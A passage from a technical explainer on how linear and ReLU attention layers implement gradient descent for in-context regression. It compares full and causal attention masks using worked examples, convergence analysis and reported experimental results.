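| 0 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 2.3) | (2, 0.6) | (1, −0.7) |
| 2 | (1, 1.95) | (2, −0.1) | (1, −1.05) |

The residuals match those of ordinary gradient descent, and the query slot holds $-0.7$ and $-1.05$. These values are the negated slopes only because the query is 1. With 20-dimensional inputs, the query slot holds a single number, $-w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, so recovering $w$ would take 20 linearly independent queries.

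Akyürek and colleagues' chain stores $w$ in one column and passes it to the right. Here the same information is spread across the residuals of all the examples, and every layer has to update each residual using all the others. The proof therefore needs full attention among the examples, and the same weights compute something else under a causal mask.

### Why the query must not read itself

The sums above run over the $n$ examples and leave out the query, which has no label. Von Oswald and colleagues exclude the query from the keys and values, but say this is unnecessary if $w_0$ is close to zero. That is right for a single layer, because the query's label slot contains 0, so its value vector is zero and adds nothing to the sum.

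In the second layer, the slot contains −0.7. If the query can attend to itself, the layer treats this number as the residual of a false example $(1, 0)$, which moves the prediction towards zero. The second layer then produces −0.98 instead of −1.05.

Adding layers makes this worse. As the examples approach the least-squares fit, their combined contribution to the query's update approaches zero, while the query's contribution to its own update continues. The prediction peaks at about 1.06 after three layers and then falls towards 0. If the examples can also attend to the query, the network runs gradient descent on three examples and its prediction converges to $7/6$, about 1.17, instead of 1.4.

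Ding and colleagues raise the problem in a footnote and say that the original paper did not consider it. That is a little harsh, since the original construction does leave the query out. However, the paper treats this as optional, and its reason for doing so fails from the second layer on. An ordinary causal mask doesn't solve the problem, because it lets every position attend to itself.

### The older identity

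The step that moves $x_j$ outside the sum is a special case of a general fact about linear attention. For any keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and query vector $q$,

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)\, q .$$

The left side is attention without softmax, and the right side multiplies $q$ by a matrix built from the prompt. Each term $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix containing every product of an entry of $v_i$ with an entry of $k_i$.

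*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) concludes from this identity that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a design from the early 1990s in which a network with ordinary "slow" weights sets the "fast" weights of a second network by adding outer products to them. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues (2016) with showing the link to unnormalised attention. It also applies the identity in the other direction, writing the predictions of a linear layer trained in the usual way as attention over the inputs and error signals from its training.

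Von Oswald and colleagues say they build on the work of Schlag and colleagues. They add a choice of keys and values that makes the matrix a gradient. This works because the gradient of the squared error is also a sum of outer products, each of an error with an input.

Schlag and colleagues also point out a weakness of adding outer products. Looking up a key returns exactly the value stored with it only if the keys are perpendicular and of unit length. Otherwise, the result also includes contributions from other values. For the same reason, a single regression step from zero doesn't fit examples whose inputs aren't perpendicular.

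Their remedy changes the layer. Before storing a new pair, it looks up what the current matrix $W$ returns for the key, and it adds only a correction:

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta_i\,(v_i - W k_i)\,k_i^\top .$$

This is the delta rule, which dates from 1960. With $x_i$ as the key and $y_i$ as the value, it is a single-sample gradient step with step size $\beta_i$. Schlag and colleagues compute $\beta_i$ from the token and transform the keys first. With $\beta_i$ fixed at 0.2 and untransformed keys, one such layer would take the running example from 0 to 0.6 to 0.92. Akyürek and colleagues need two groups of layers for the same online pass. The layer also works strictly from left to right, but it is no longer a standard attention layer, since each update depends on the matrix produced by the previous one. Von Oswald and colleagues keep standard linear attention and get the correction by stacking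 layers, each of which fits the error remaining after the earlier ones.

### A matrix in place of the step size

The score $x_i \cdot x_j$ treats all directions of the input alike. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow a score of $x_i^\top A\, x_j$, where $A$ is a $d \times d$ matrix in the layer's weights. If $A$ is symmetric, the same regrouping as before shows that the layer now computes

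$$w \leftarrow w + A\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w \cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

This is preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in others. Setting $A = \eta I$ gives plain gradient descent. Each layer can have its own matrix, and Ahn and colleagues prove that $L$ layers then perform $L$ preconditioned steps starting from zero.

The gain can be large when some input coordinates vary much less than others. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 1 in every prompt, the second has variance 1/16, and the two are uncorrelated. With a step size of 1 and many examples, plain descent gets the first weight nearly right in one layer, but each layer closes only about 6% of the remaining gap in the second. Multiplying the gradient by the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 16 corrects both weights at the same speed.

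Since $A$ is part of the weights, it can only correct for a shape that all prompts share. Newton's method, which minimizes a squared-error loss in one step, would need $A = n(XX^\top)^{-1}$, where the columns of $X$ are this prompt's inputs. This matrix depends on the prompt, so no fixed $A$ can implement Newton's method for every prompt.

### Starting somewhere other than zero

Starting from a non-zero $w_0$ may help a network if the hidden vectors $w$ of different prompts are similar. The entry $w_0$ in $V$ allows this. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues prove that the layers then take full-batch steps from $w_0$, but each label slot holds $y_j - (w^{(l)} - w_0) \cdot x_j$. If the query's label slot starts empty, its final value therefore leaves out $w_0$'s contribution to the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by starting the query's slot at $-w_0 \cdot x_{\text{query}}$.

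*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the adjustment once, before the first attention layer. An embedding layer subtracts $w_0 \cdot x$ from every label slot, including the query's. Each example's slot then holds its residual, the query's slot holds the negative of its prediction, and $V$ no longer needs $w_0$. With $w_0 = 1$, the tokens of the running example become $(1, 2)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. One attention layer turns them into $(1, 1.8)$, $(2, -0.4)$ and $(1, -1.2)$, which are the correct values for a slope of 1.2.

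Li and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 covers $L$ full-batch steps from any starting point, with any matrix in place of each step size. They present the arbitrary starting point as an advance on earlier multi-step constructions, but Ding and colleagues already had it for an ordinary step size, so the new part is combining it with a matrix. In Li and colleagues' classification task, the hidden vectors scatter around a common direction, and the starting point stores the information the network has before it receives any examples.

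### Correcting the curvature from the prompt

Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a layer that adapts to the individual prompt. They call the resulting algorithm GD++. It changes the upper left blocks of two matrices, from zero to $I$ in $V$ and from $\frac{\eta}{n}I$ to $-\gamma I$ in $P$. The label slots still get their gradient step, but the layer now changes the inputs too:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma\, XX^\top)\,x_j .$$

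After one or more such layers, each input $x_j$ has become $Hx_j$, where $H$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on $XX^\top$ and the constants $\gamma$. The score in the next layer is $Hx_i \cdot Hx_j = x_i^\top H^2 x_j$. So $H^2$ plays the role of $A$, but the network computes it from the prompt.

The running example needs a second dimension to show the effect, because one dimension has only one curvature. Adding a constant second coordinate of 1 to each input gives the small model an intercept. The inputs become $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the line $y = 4 - x$ fits both labels exactly. The eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which measure the curvature in the two main directions, are 6.85 and 0.15, a ratio of 47. Even with the best constant step size, each step of plain descent leaves 96% of the gap.

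The transformation turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. This shrinks large eigenvalues much more than small ones, as long as they stay well below $1/\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Larger original eigenvalue becomes | Smaller becomes | Ratio of larger to smaller result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.85 | 0.15 | 47 |
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 26 |

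With $\gamma = 0.12$, a well-chosen next step leaves 21% of the gap, but with $\gamma = 0.15$, the transformation nearly removes the steep direction and creates a new imbalance. Because $\gamma$ is fixed in the weights, the same value has to work for the whole range of prompts.

Von Oswald and colleagues offer this argument about eigenvalues as a heuristic. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove a convergence rate. For prompts whose eigenvalues lie in a known range with ratio $\kappa$, suitable constants bring GD++ within a relative error $\epsilon$ of the least-squares prediction in a number of layers of order

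$$\log \kappa + \log\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} .$$

Plain gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, so doubling the number of correct digits doubles the number of steps. GD++ needs only a constant number of extra layers for the same improvement, which is typical of second-order methods like Newton's. It converges this fast because each layer's new $XX^\top$ is a cubic polynomial in the old one, so the degree can triple with every layer, while a plain gradient step raises the degree of the solution by only one.

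### Tasks that are not linear

Everything so far fits a linear function of the input, and more layers of linear attention don't change that. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, whatever the weights, the query's label slot always holds $-w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ for some vector $w$ computed from the examples. The prediction is therefore linear in the query, even though $w$ can depend on the examples in a highly non-linear way. They also show that the label slots of the examples cannot closely approximate even the square of the first input coordinate.

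Von Oswald and colleagues get around this with a feed-forward network before the attention layer. It replaces each input $x$ with a vector of features $m(x)$ and leaves the label alone. The same attention weights then take a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(w \cdot m(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

With $m(x) = (x, x^2)$, for example, the layer fits a parabola through the origin. The score between two tokens is now the kernel function $m(x_i) \cdot m(x_j)$, and repeated steps solve kernel regression. In the simplest version with several layers, only the first feed-forward network is active. The feature map is therefore the same for every prompt, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights applied to its output. Giannou and colleagues' looped program also trains the hidden layer that produces the features.

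Von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on sine waves. Each prompt had ten points from a curve $a \sin(\rho + x)$, with a random amplitude $a$ and phase $\rho$. They trained a feed-forward network followed by one linear attention layer and compared it with a feed-forward network trained for one explicit gradient step on its output weights. The two gave similar curves before and after the step.

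The task suits fixed features unusually well. Because

$$a\sin(\rho + x) = (a\cos\rho)\sin x + (a\sin\rho)\cos x,$$

every curve in the family is a linear combination of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, and a feed-forward network that supplies those two features reduces the problem to linear regression in two dimensions. If the frequency also varied freely from prompt to prompt, no finite set of fixed features would fit every curve exactly.

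## What does the causal mask do to that construction?

Ding and colleagues keep the weights of von Oswald and colleagues' layer and change only which tokens each position can attend to. With a causal mask, the position of example $j$ sums over the first $j$ examples instead of all $n$, so layer $l$ lowers its label slot by

$$r_j^{(l-1)} - r_j^{(l)} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j} (x_i \cdot x_j)\, r_i^{(l-1)} .$$

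The query still attends to every example and, as before, not to itself.

### A weight vector for every position

With full attention, all the residuals come from one weight vector. The mask makes this impossible, because different positions have access to different examples. Ding and colleagues therefore give each position its own vector $w_j$, starting at zero, and prove by the same kind of induction that the label slot of example $j$ holds $y_j - w_j^{(l)} \cdot x_j$, where

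$$w_j^{(l)} = w_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\bigl(y_i - w_i^{(l-1)} \cdot x_i\bigr)\,x_i .$$

The query's prediction uses the last of these vectors, $w_n$.

This resembles gradient descent on the first $j$ examples, but it computes the residual of example $i$ with that example's own vector $w_i$. Gradient descent would need $w_j$, which position $i$ can't compute under the mask.

The first layer still gives the query the right answer. All the vectors are zero at that point, so every residual equals its label, and the query adds up the same terms as it would with full attention. But the layer also updates the examples, and the early ones get an incomplete update. In the running example, the residual of $(1, 3)$ falls from 3 to 2.7 instead of 2.3, because its position receives no correction from $(2, 2)$. In the second layer, the query reads 2.7 and moves by $0.1 \cdot (2.7 \cdot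 1 + 0.6 \cdot 2) = 0.39$ instead of 0.35. From then on the two networks disagree:

| Layers | Residual at (1, 3), causal | Residual at (2, 2), causal | Prediction, causal | Prediction, full attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.43 | −0.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.19 | −0.59 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.59 | −0.88 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
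| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.40 |

The causal prediction rises past the least-squares value of 1.4, peaks after six layers and then falls to 1, the slope that fits the last example exactly. After four layers it is 1.397, closer to least squares than full attention gets at that depth (1.313). This is a coincidence of the numbers used here, but it shows that a result about the limit may not describe a network with few layers well.

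### Where the layers converge

To find the limit, it helps to look at how much of each input the vectors contain. In every layer, the stored residual of example $i$ adds the same multiple of $x_i$ to $w_i$ and to the vector of every later position. The positions therefore share one list of coefficients, and $w_j = a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_j x_j$. Each layer changes the coefficients by

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \frac{\eta}{n}\Bigl(y_i - \sum_{k=1}^{i} a_k\, (x_k \cdot x_i)\Bigr).$$

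They stop changing when the bracket is zero for every example. For the running example, this gives two equations:

$$3 = 1 \cdot a_1, \qquad 2 = 2\,a_1 + 4\,a_2 .$$

The first gives $a_1 = 3$, and the second then gives $a_2 = -1$. The first position ends with a slope of 3 and the second with $3 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = 1$.

Proposition 4 puts these equations in matrix form, $y = a^* T$. The entry of $T$ in row $k$ and column $i$ is $x_k \cdot x_i$ when $k \le i$ and zero otherwise. Because $T$ is triangular, the system can be solved one example at a time, and it always has a solution if no input is zero. All the residuals therefore vanish in the limit. This happens even in the running example, where no single slope fits both examples, because each position fits its own example with its own weight vector. With full attention, the residuals in the running example settle at 1.6 and −0.8.

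The proposition also gives the speed of convergence. Each layer multiplies the gap between the current and final coefficients by $I - \frac{\eta}{n}T$, a triangular matrix whose eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, $1 - \frac{\eta}{n}\lVert x_i \rVert^2$. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.6, and the prediction after $l$ layers is $1 + 0.9^l - 2 \cdot 0.6^l$. The $0.9^l$ term decays slowly, so the prediction stays noticeably above its limit of 1 for dozens of layers.

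If all the inputs have the same norm, a finite network can reach the limit exactly. Setting $\eta/n$ to $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$ makes the diagonal entries zero. The first coefficient is then correct after one layer, the second after two, and so on. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) proves this for a closely related causal method, in which $t$ layers are enough for $t$ tokens. Dividing the second example by 2 changes the running prompt to $(1, 3), (1, 1)$. With $\eta/n = 1$, the prediction is 4 after one layer and exactly 1 after two.

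### One online step per position

The triangular system hides a familiar algorithm. The equation for example $j+1$ is

$$y_{j+1} = w_j^* \cdot x_{j+1} + a_{j+1}^*\,\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $w_j^*$ is the limiting vector of the previous position. Solving for $a_{j+1}^*$ and adding the new term to $w_j^*$ gives Proposition 5:

$$w_{j+1}^* = w_j^* + \frac{1}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}\,\bigl(y_{j+1} - w_j^* \cdot x_{j+1}\bigr)\,x_{j+1} .$$

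This is online gradient descent with step size $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$. It takes one step per example, along the positions rather than the layers. Outside the special case above, the network needs infinitely many layers to complete the pass. The step size $\eta$ stored in the weights affects how fast the layers converge, but not the limit they converge to.

The limit depends on the order of the examples. With $(2, 2)$ first and $(1, 3)$ last, it is 3 instead of 1. One dimension is an extreme case because a single example determines the slope, so the limit depends only on the last example. In $d$ dimensions, the condition $w \cdot x = y$ fixes the component of $w$ along $x$ and leaves the other $d - 1$ components free. The update projects $w$ onto the nearest point that fits the newest example exactly, which changes $w$ only in the direction of $x$.

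Projecting onto one equation at a time is Kaczmarz's method for solving linear systems, published in 1937. It was rediscovered in 1970 for reconstructing images in tomography (Marshall and Mickelin, 2022, *An optimal scheduled learning rate for a randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*). In *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, Zou, Ren and Liu (2026) prove that this projection is a normalised gradient step, and that its length minimises the newest example's loss. They scale the step by a learned gate and use it as the update rule of a recurrent layer, similar to Schlag and colleagues' delta rule. With the gate fully open and forgetting switched off, the equations they solve inside that layer reduce to Ding and colleagues' triangular system. A single recurrent layer can therefore compute the weight vector that the masked attention stack only approaches.

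### Is the limit "not optimal"?

Ding and colleagues call causal language models "not optimal" for in-context learning in their title, and write in their abstract that optimality is not guaranteed even with infinitely many examples. They argue that online gradient descent is known to reach the optimal solution only if its step size shrinks, and the step size here does not. This is true for noisy labels, but when the labels are exact, the true $w$ satisfies every equation, so no projection can move the estimate further from it.

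The rate is easy to work out. Write $e$ for the difference between the current estimate and the true $w$. A projection removes the part of $e$ that points along the new input and leaves the rest. If the inputs are independent and favour no direction, that part makes up $1/d$ of the squared length of $e$ on average. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_n \rVert^2 = \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{d}\Bigr)^{n}\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

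*A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*, by Strohmer and Vershynin, proves a bound of this kind for general systems of equations without noise. The method picks equations at random, choosing those with longer inputs more often. On average, the squared error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The factor depends on how evenly the inputs cover the different directions.

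In Ding and colleagues' test of the construction, the inputs have 16 coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The squared weight error starts at 16 on average, and each coordinate of the query has variance $1/3$, so the expected test error in the limit is

$$\frac{16}{3}\Bigl(\frac{15}{16}\Bigr)^{n} .$$

This gives 0.40 for 40 examples and drops below 0.01 at 98. Ding and colleagues' results fit both figures. With 40 examples, they report that the query error stays above 0.1 however many layers they add, although the examples' residuals decay towards zero. When they compute the limit directly for longer prompts, the error falls below 0.01 only with more than 100 examples. They accept that the error eventually converges for these inputs, so their experiment contradicts the broadest reading of their claim.

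Least squares recovers $w$ exactly from 16 examples if the labels are exact and the inputs are linearly independent. The causal limit still needs about six times as many to bring the error below 0.01, which is a lot for few-shot prompts because they are usually short.

Convergence slows further when the inputs are not centred on zero. Ding and colleagues shift every coordinate by 1, 2 or 3 and find that each increase makes it slower. The shift makes the inputs nearly parallel, so successive projections remove almost the same part of the error. A rough calculation that treats all inputs as equally long suggests that each example removes about 0.4% of the squared weight error with a shift of 3, compared with 6% for centred inputs. With that shift, about a quarter of the squared error would remain after 300 examples. Real features are seldom centred, and a constant coordinate for the intercept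 has the same effect, so this case may matter more than the centred one.

More examples don't solve the problem when labels are noisy. The final estimate fits the newest label exactly, including its noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, each step adds about $\sigma^2/\lVert x \rVert^2$ to the squared weight error and removes $1/d$ of the existing error. These effects balance when the weight error contributes about $\sigma^2$ to the test error, as much as the noise in the query's own label. With least squares, this contribution shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

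Needell's *Randomized Kaczmarz solver for noisy linear systems* (2009) proves a general bound of this form, in which the error falls as fast as in the noiseless case until it reaches a threshold. Marshall and Mickelin show that when the noise is independent, the error can keep falling past that threshold if the step stays near full length while the error is larger than the noise, then shrinks roughly like one over the number of steps. The masked stack has no such schedule, since its limit always takes the full step.

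Ding and colleagues also try dividing by $j$, the number of examples that position $j$ can read, instead of $n$. ReLU attention with a causal mask normalises in a similar way. Dividing by $j$ makes things worse because the limiting algorithm then multiplies the old weight vector by $j/(j+1)$ before each projection, pulling it towards zero even when it was already correct. The layers also converge much more slowly.

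### Trained transformers do better than the limit

Ding and colleagues set the weights by hand in the linear-attention test. To find out whether the causal mask's disadvantage carries over to trained networks, they train 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of regression task, with 40 examples per prompt. Some have separate weights for each layer, and others repeat one layer 24 times, which is closer to the construction. With separate weights, the test error is 0.0025 for full attention among the examples and 0.016 for the causal mask. With a repeated layer, it is 0.0086 for full attention and 0.19 for the causal mask.

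Full attention wins clearly, but the comparison with the theoretical limit is more informative. Ding and colleagues also test the networks on shorter prompts, so the formula above can be checked at four lengths:

| Examples in the prompt | Predicted causal limit | Causal, repeated layer | Causal, separate layers | Full attention, separate layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
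| 24 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.0095 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |

At 40 examples, the causal network with separate layers has about one twenty-fifth of the error of the online algorithm, so it must have learned something better than running that algorithm to completion. Even the repeated-layer network has lower error than the completed algorithm at every length. The full-attention network still has some error, so it isn't doing exact least squares, which would leave none with clean labels.

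Ding and colleagues point to a resemblance between the trained networks and the theory. When they read out predictions from the intermediate layers of the repeated-layer networks, the error with causal attention at first falls about as fast as the error with full attention, then slows down. We would expect this from a network approaching a poor stationary point, but many other iterative methods would give a similar curve.

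Some of the gap also comes from training. Shuffling the examples during training lowers the causal network's error on a three-class classification task from 32.1% to 26.2%, close to the 26.1% for full attention. On linear regression, shuffling lowers the causal network's error only to 0.011, compared with 0.0026 for full attention. When training data are scarce, both networks memorise their training prompts, but the full-attention network starts to generalise sooner. The causal mask may therefore make a good algorithm harder to learn as well as harder to carry out.

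The query can still use every example under the causal mask. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) compares training objectives that predict from the preceding examples with ones that predict from all the other examples. In its theory, both have the same main statistical rates. The theory treats the prediction as a function of the examples as a set and does not model the layers that compute it. That fits the view that the loss in Ding and colleagues' construction comes from how the layers process the examples.

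### Prefix and causal language models

For language models, Ding and colleagues pretrain decoder-only versions of Google's T5 from scratch, one with each mask, and then fine-tune both on instructions. They test them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with five examples per prompt, and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with three. Accuracy in per cent:

| Model size | MMLU, prefix | MMLU, causal | BBH, prefix | BBH, causal |
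| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| Large | 32.0 | 26.9 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| XL | 39.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 32.0 |

The comparison is fair in that each model was trained with its own mask from the start, but the pretraining task was to restore missing stretches of text, whereas GPT-style models learn to predict the next word. This task may have hurt the causal models, since two of the three score only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. In further tests on PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained with a mixture of objectives, the prefix mask outscores the causal mask by 3.3 to 3.8 points on MMLU after fine-tuning.

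We can't tell from these scores which algorithm a model uses. Five exam questions don't share a hidden $w$ that a regression step could estimate. In a language model, the prefix mask also lets examples attend not only to later examples but to the question the model has to answer. Because each example spans many tokens, the mask lets the beginning of a question attend to its end as well.

One of Ding and colleagues' experiments partly separates these effects. They fine-tune PaLI-X, an image-and-text model, to write captions, and compare three masks on its encoder: fully causal, block-causal and prefix. The block-causal mask lets the tokens within an example attend to each other but hides later examples. With four examples, the three masks score 102.3, 104.8 and 106.7, respectively. More than half of the prefix mask's gain over the causal mask comes from attention within examples, which the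 regression theory doesn't cover because each of its examples is a single token. With eight examples, the scores are 104.9, 106.0 and 107.5, and slightly more than half of the gain comes from attention to later examples.

Recent comparisons give mixed results for the prefix mask. The cleanest result in its favour comes from *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025), which adapts Google's Gemma 2 into models with a separate encoder for the prompt. Making that encoder causal lowers the average score of a model with a two-billion-parameter encoder and decoder by 4.1 points after pretraining and 4.7 after instruction tuning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to choose between options, using the same starting checkpoint and data and changing only the attention mask. Full attention within the prompt helps at four of five model sizes, by up to 2.4 points, while repeated runs differ by 0.2 to 0.7 points.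 *Project Ariadne* (2026), which generates routes for chemical synthesis, finds no overall benefit from the prefix mask. In its 24-layer comparison, the causal mask gives better top-1 and top-10 accuracy for every type of prompt evaluated.

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares prefix-trained encoder-decoders with causal decoders at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. After pretraining, the causal decoders are far better at learning from a few examples, but after instruction tuning the two are about equal. The architectures differ in more than their masks, and the encoder-decoders learn to predict only half as many tokens, so this result doesn't refute Ding and colleagues. It does show that other design choices can outweigh the mask's effect. The causal decoders also improve substantially when they are allowed full attention over the input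 during fine-tuning.

Ding and colleagues do not claim that switching to the prefix mask without retraining would necessarily help a model pretrained only with causal attention. In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) find that such models do poorly when evaluated with full attention, but that devoting as little as 1/256 of the training to a second objective with full attention is enough to fix this.

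### Does the last example dominate?

The limiting algorithm always fits the last example exactly, so a language model that ran it should be sensitive to the order of its examples. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that causal models are more sensitive to order than prefix models on MMLU and a sentiment task, and hypothesizes that the mask is the cause. The mask can also make order matter without any learning from examples. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tests 21 decoder-only models on questions about a passage and finds accuracy 14.7 points higher when the passage comes before the question and answer options than when it comes after them. When the passage comes last, the mask prevents the question and option tokens from attending to it.

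*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies trained language models and finds that reordering twelve examples leaves the average margin of the model's answer unchanged, although it shifts the margin noticeably on many individual prompts. The attention heads that read the examples favour late ones, but a second group of heads cancels this preference on average. When the experimenters disable 24 heads in that group, the model favours whichever label came last. The masked linear stack has no means of making this correction.

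## Can a decoder run full-batch gradient descent after all?

Under the causal mask, von Oswald and colleagues' layers fail to implement full-batch gradient descent from the second step on, because the query uses residuals that earlier positions computed without access to later examples. But the query position can read every example, so if it keeps the running weight vector in its own token, it can compute the residuals itself. Bai and colleagues store the weight vector this way. They prove their results for full attention and explain in an appendix how to adapt them to decoders.

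### A weight vector in every token

Their construction uses the joined format with some extra slots:

$$z_j = (x_j,\ y_j,\ w,\ 1,\ t_j).$$

The query has 0 in its label slot. The flag $t_j$ is 1 for an example and 0 for the query. Every token starts with $w = 0$, and each layer updates $w$ in all the tokens and leaves the other slots unchanged.

For squared error, a gradient step subtracts $\eta$ times the average of $(w \cdot x_j - y_j)\,x_j$ from $w$. One attention layer can compute this whole expression:

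- The position that takes the step puts $w$ and $-1$ into its query vector.
- Example $j$ puts $x_j$ and $y_j$ into its key, so the score is $w \cdot x_j - y_j$.
- Example $j$ also supplies $x_j$ as its value, which the layer multiplies by $-\eta$ and adds to the slots of $w$.

ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero, so squared error needs two heads. Because $u = \max(0, u) - \max(0, -u)$, one head can handle the examples whose predictions are too high, and the other can handle those whose predictions are too low. In the running example with $\eta = 0.2$, the third layer starts from $w = 1.05$. The prediction for $(2, 2)$ is 0.1 too high, and the first head changes the slope by −0.02. The prediction for $(1, 3)$ is 1.95 too low, and the second head changes the slope by 0.195. The new slope is 1.225, the same as in ordinary gradient descent.

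The layer also has to ignore the query token, which would otherwise act as a false example with label 0. Each key therefore has a slot containing $R(1 - t_j)$, and each query vector has −2 in the same place. This lowers the score of the query token by $2R$ and leaves the examples' scores unchanged. $R$ is a bound on the size of the scores, fixed in advance, so the ReLU turns the query token's score into zero. (Partway through the printed proof, the penalty moves from the query to the examples. The matrices are right if the flag is 1 on the examples, as here.)

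### One head per ReLU

Bai and colleagues' Proposition C.2 covers many losses besides squared error. If $\ell(s, y)$ is the loss for prediction $s$ and label $y$, the gradient of the empirical risk is the average of $\partial_s \ell(w \cdot x_j,\, y_j)\,x_j$, where $\partial_s \ell$ is the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $s$. This differs from the squared-error gradient only in the factor multiplying $x_j$.

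A single head can apply a ReLU to any fixed linear combination of $w \cdot x_j$, $y_j$ and 1, since its query vector can contain $(a_m w,\, b_m,\, d_m)$. The value matrix can multiply the result by a constant $c_m$. Together, $M$ heads compute

$$f(s, y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \max(0,\ a_m s + b_m y + d_m).$$

This is a small neural network with one hidden layer, in which each head computes one hidden unit. Such sums can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of two variables. If $f$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\partial_s \ell$ for all predictions and labels up to size $R$, the new $w$ is within $\epsilon\,\eta B_x$ of the result of an exact gradient step, where $B_x$ is the largest input norm.

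In logistic regression, for example, the labels are 0 or 1, the predicted probability is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the derivative of the loss is that probability minus the label. A sum of ReLUs in $s$ is a chain of straight segments. Four equal segments between $s = -4$ and $s = 4$ approximate the probability curve to within about 0.04, and eight do so to within about 0.01. Each segment takes one head, and the starting height of the curve and the label take one each, so the totals are six and ten heads. Bai and colleagues' general bound, in which the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, is much looser because it also has to cover losses that are harder to approximate.

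Penalties on $w$ need small additions. For ridge regression, a third head adds $-\eta\lambda w$. The Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which has no derivative at zero, so Bai and colleagues use proximal gradient descent. After an ordinary gradient step, the feed-forward network moves each coordinate of $w$ towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and stops it at zero:

$$w \leftarrow \max(0,\ w - \eta\lambda) - \max(0,\ -w - \eta\lambda).$$

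With $\lambda = 0.5$, the slope in the running example goes through 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05 on its way to 1.2 instead of 1.4.

### How the error adds up

Theorem 13 turns the single step into a full algorithm. For a loss that is convex in the prediction, a transformer with $L + 1$ attention layers and no feed-forward networks approximates $L$ steps of full-batch gradient descent from zero. The first $L$ layers are identical copies of the gradient layer, and the last multiplies $w$ by the query input. After layer $l$, the stored vector is within

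$$l \cdot \epsilon\,\eta B_x$$

of the vector that exact gradient descent would have reached. The final prediction is off by at most $L\,\epsilon\,\eta B_x^2$.

The theorem holds for every prompt whose inputs and labels stay within fixed bounds and whose empirical risk has a minimiser of limited norm and curvature of at most $2/\eta$. In the running example, the curvature is 2.5 and the limit is 10. The approximation error per step must also be small compared with the allowed size of $w$, so that the stored vector stays in the range where the heads are accurate.

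The error grows only linearly because exact gradient steps on the same convex risk never move two weight vectors further apart, as long as the step size is within the limit. An error from an early layer therefore doesn't grow in later ones, and each layer adds at most the error from its own step. In the running example, each step halves the error carried over from earlier layers.

This argument fails for neural networks with a hidden layer because their risk isn't convex in the weights. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer with $2L$ layers that takes $L$ approximate gradient steps for a network of the form $\sum_k u_k\, r(v_k \cdot x)$, where $r$ is a smooth activation function and both $u_k$ and $v_k$ are trainable. Each step is still close to a gradient step, but the distance from the exact gradient descent path can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

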